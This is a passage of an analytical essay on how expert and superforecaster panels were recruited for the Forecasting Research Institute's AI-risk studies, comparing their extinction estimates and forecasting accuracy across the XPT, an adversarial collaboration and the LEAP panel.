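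It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that mostly worried people take part, because they may also be the ones who answer surveys. One reader of the AI results pointed out that only 17% of the researchers approached for a large 2022 survey had responded. The half who answered at or above the survey's median were therefore less than 9% of everyone asked, and the views of the 83% who didn't respond are unknown.

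The XPT's participants had also seen earlier estimates, because FRI's background material on AI risk listed seven, four of them exactly 5%. In the first stage the AI experts' median was 6%. A participant who gave 22% suspected that many others had treated Ord's 10% as the pessimistic extreme and didn't want to go beyond it. The superforecasters had the same list and gave 0.5%, so the list did not determine anyone's answer. But experts without a firm view could easily have settled near 5%, and FRI would then have partly caused the match with earlier studies.

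## Later studies with other panels and with scored forecasts

If the makeup of the panels explains the XPT's results, different panels should give different results. FRI first tried another panel in April and May 2023, in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The participants were 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how FRI found them. The sceptics had all taken part in the XPT, put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through others in EA. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about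 AI, and several had good forecasting records.

This largely answers Alexander's worry that the XPT's AI experts might have been people who make robot arms. But EA contacts had referred the concerned group, so it doesn't address the complaint that the experts came from EA.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI also tried to make sure participants engaged with one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

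The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. That made the question slightly broader than the XPT's question about extinction.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
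| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI risk that spring, so even the small drop from 25% to 20% was not mainly due to the sceptics.

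At the end, both groups could list the other side's best arguments in roughly the terms that side used. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that lack of engagement did not cause the XPT's disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' favourite argument was the reverse, that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Still, after 80 hours on the subject, the sceptics clearly knew the case for worry, and it hardly changed their minds.

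The participants and FRI also came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the disagreement between a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

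This is partly a matter of arithmetic rather than stubbornness. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might later hold, so someone at 0.1% can expect at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%. A question can still matter a lot if it resolves in the surprising direction, and the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds where theoretical arguments had not.

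The project can't show how much experts or superforecasters in general disagree, because FRI picked people who disagreed. The sceptics were also unusually hard to persuade. They had already spent four months in the XPT and still forecast below 1%, so FRI had excluded any superforecaster whom the arguments persuaded during the tournament.

One reader of the institute's post thought that failing to convince people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that an argument is weak. This point would be stronger if FRI had drawn its superforecasters at random. The reader also made the fair point that AI safety researchers have more to lose from changing their minds than superforecasters do.

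The project also could not separate knowledge of AI from membership of a community, since the concerned group had both. One result suggests that community matters. For each group, a highly informative question about AI risk was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind among colleagues they trust as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it means that recruiting through one network can bring in many people whose opinions depend on one another.

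### How the XPT's forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has scored 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, and superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate on them. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The educated members of the public whom FRI also surveyed were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

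The two groups were not equally accurate on AI. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (reading comprehension) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school students).

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
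| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected an AI to win its first Olympiad gold later than it did. The superforecasters had predicted 2035 and the experts 2030.

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour if the four questions were independent, but the questions are closely related because the same rapid improvement in language models decided all of them. Together they may therefore provide little more evidence than a single question on which the experts gave the outcome two to four times as much probability.

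The results on the climate questions are another reason for caution about the AI experts' better scores. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did on both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI, where change was fast, and less accurate on green technology, where it was slow. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, in which case the AI experts' better scores only partly reflect superior knowledge.

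Even so, the superforecasters' record elsewhere did not make them better at forecasting AI. The overall tie does not show this, because most of the 38 questions were not about AI. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecaster does well on those by expecting little change. Two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters.

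The same mixture of subjects limits FRI's finding that accuracy was not correlated with worry about long-run risks. A participant could have forecast AI very well and hydrogen poorly. It would be more useful to know whether the people who were right about AI also gave higher probabilities of extinction from AI.

Forecasts made after the XPT show a similar order. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the result favors his earlier view, though he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

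In April and May 2026, FRI asked a new panel how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. This time the superforecasters did not expect slower progress than the experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 among experts. Before the survey closed, a test of a new Anthropic model had already put the figure at 3.1 hours, about twice what it had been when the survey opened.

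Almost all the forecasts scored so far are about how fast AI improves rather than what it would do, so these findings don't settle the argument about extinction.

### Machine-learning authors and other forecasters

The AI Impacts surveys, whose method Karger wanted to follow, question people who have published at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers took part, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years.

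This outcome is broader and covers a longer period than the XPT's, so the XPT's 3% looks ordinary by comparison. If FRI had recruited a panel far more worried than the field, the conference authors would likely have given a much lower figure, but they did not.

Low response rates, such as the 17% in 2022, weaken this comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two findings on who responds. In an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, researchers in theoretical AI were more likely to reply and more likely to worry. In the first AI Impacts survey, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than nonrespondents, and less experienced and less cited researchers tended to be more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive. The first finding suggests that surveys may overstate concern. The second is about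 dates rather than danger, so it is less relevant to the 5%.

The makeup of a sample matters even when the sample is large. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported that first survey, found that its median date differed from another expert survey's by far less than its own Asian and North American respondents differed from each other.

The XPT's AI experts may have expected advanced AI slightly sooner than their colleagues did. Their forecast for an advanced AI system was 2046. The conference authors' median for human-level AI was 2061 in the first survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and the XPT took place between the two surveys.

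Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with a strong record in public tournaments and a long interest in AI. Several also have EA ties. In 2022, 13 of them put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. This can't be compared directly with the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, because a takeover need not kill everyone. But the difference in wording seems unlikely to account for a factor of more than 60, so skilled forecasters evidently don't all arrive at low figures.

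As with the XPT's experts, it is unclear whether Samotsvety's members were more worried because they knew more about AI or because worried people joined. The group is also small enough for one person to change its combined forecast substantially. When Samotsvety (2024) estimated the risk of a third world war, four members gave 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%, which the group combined into 15%. Without the highest forecast, the same method gives about 11%.

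At a 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. FRI's concerned group had also started at 25%. The XPT's AI experts were far lower, at 3%, even allowing for their narrower question. Whatever bias the XPT's recruitment had, it did not produce a panel with the views of the AI safety community's leading figures.

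### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's newest panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), comes closest to what Karger said he would have liked to do. It has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, FRI listed four kinds of expert: computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people in AI policy. To build the lists, it used citations, conference papers, contributions to leading AI models and employment at research institutions. The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., as in the XPT.

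LEAP also asks for much less time. The median expert took 44 minutes over each survey and the median superforecaster 90.

Of the roughly 4,000 people on FRI's expanded lists, 280 (7%) had completed a survey. The share was about 11% among policy people and 3.5% among people in industry. FRI gives more weight to the kinds of people who were less likely to join, and says this doesn't change its main conclusions. But it can only correct for characteristics it has data on, and its lists don't show how worried people were about AI before they were invited.

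Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about AI progress in 2025, though the experts expected slightly more of it. The four kinds of expert also hardly differed. If forecasts of progress depended heavily on a person's professional circle, computer scientists and economists should have been further apart.

Superforecasters' AGI timelines have since largely converged with those of experts. In the survey of April and May 2026, both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In the XPT, the superforecasters' date was 14 years later than the AI experts'. The definitions have changed, and superforecasters who agree to answer questions about AI every month may be more interested in it than most. Still, it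 is now hard to argue that superforecasters as a group are unaware of developments in AI.

They are also more optimistic about AI. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts thought it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The next survey, in May and June 2026, asked about the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined as in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans at both mental and physical work.

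The XPT's AI experts gave 12% without assuming rapid progress, so they were more worried than LEAP's experts are even in the rapid scenario. The forecasts for 2050 allow a closer comparison because they don't depend on a scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports 2% for LEAP's experts. Hadshar's write-up of the XPT reports 5% for the AI experts and 0.73% for the superforecasters. On a ratio scale, LEAP's experts are about halfway between the two XPT groups.

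This is probably the best evidence that recruitment raised the XPT experts' figures. The comparison is imperfect because LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, whom FRI would not necessarily have counted as AI experts in the XPT. LEAP's panelists had also seen four more years of news about AI, although their own answers suggest that the faster progress of those years would have raised the figure.

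Superforecasters now give smaller AI disasters a higher probability than experts do, the reverse of the earlier order. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%. For the catastrophe question, FRI's summary gives medians only for the experts, so it is unclear whether superforecasters still think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than experts do, now that the two groups expect AGI at about the same time.
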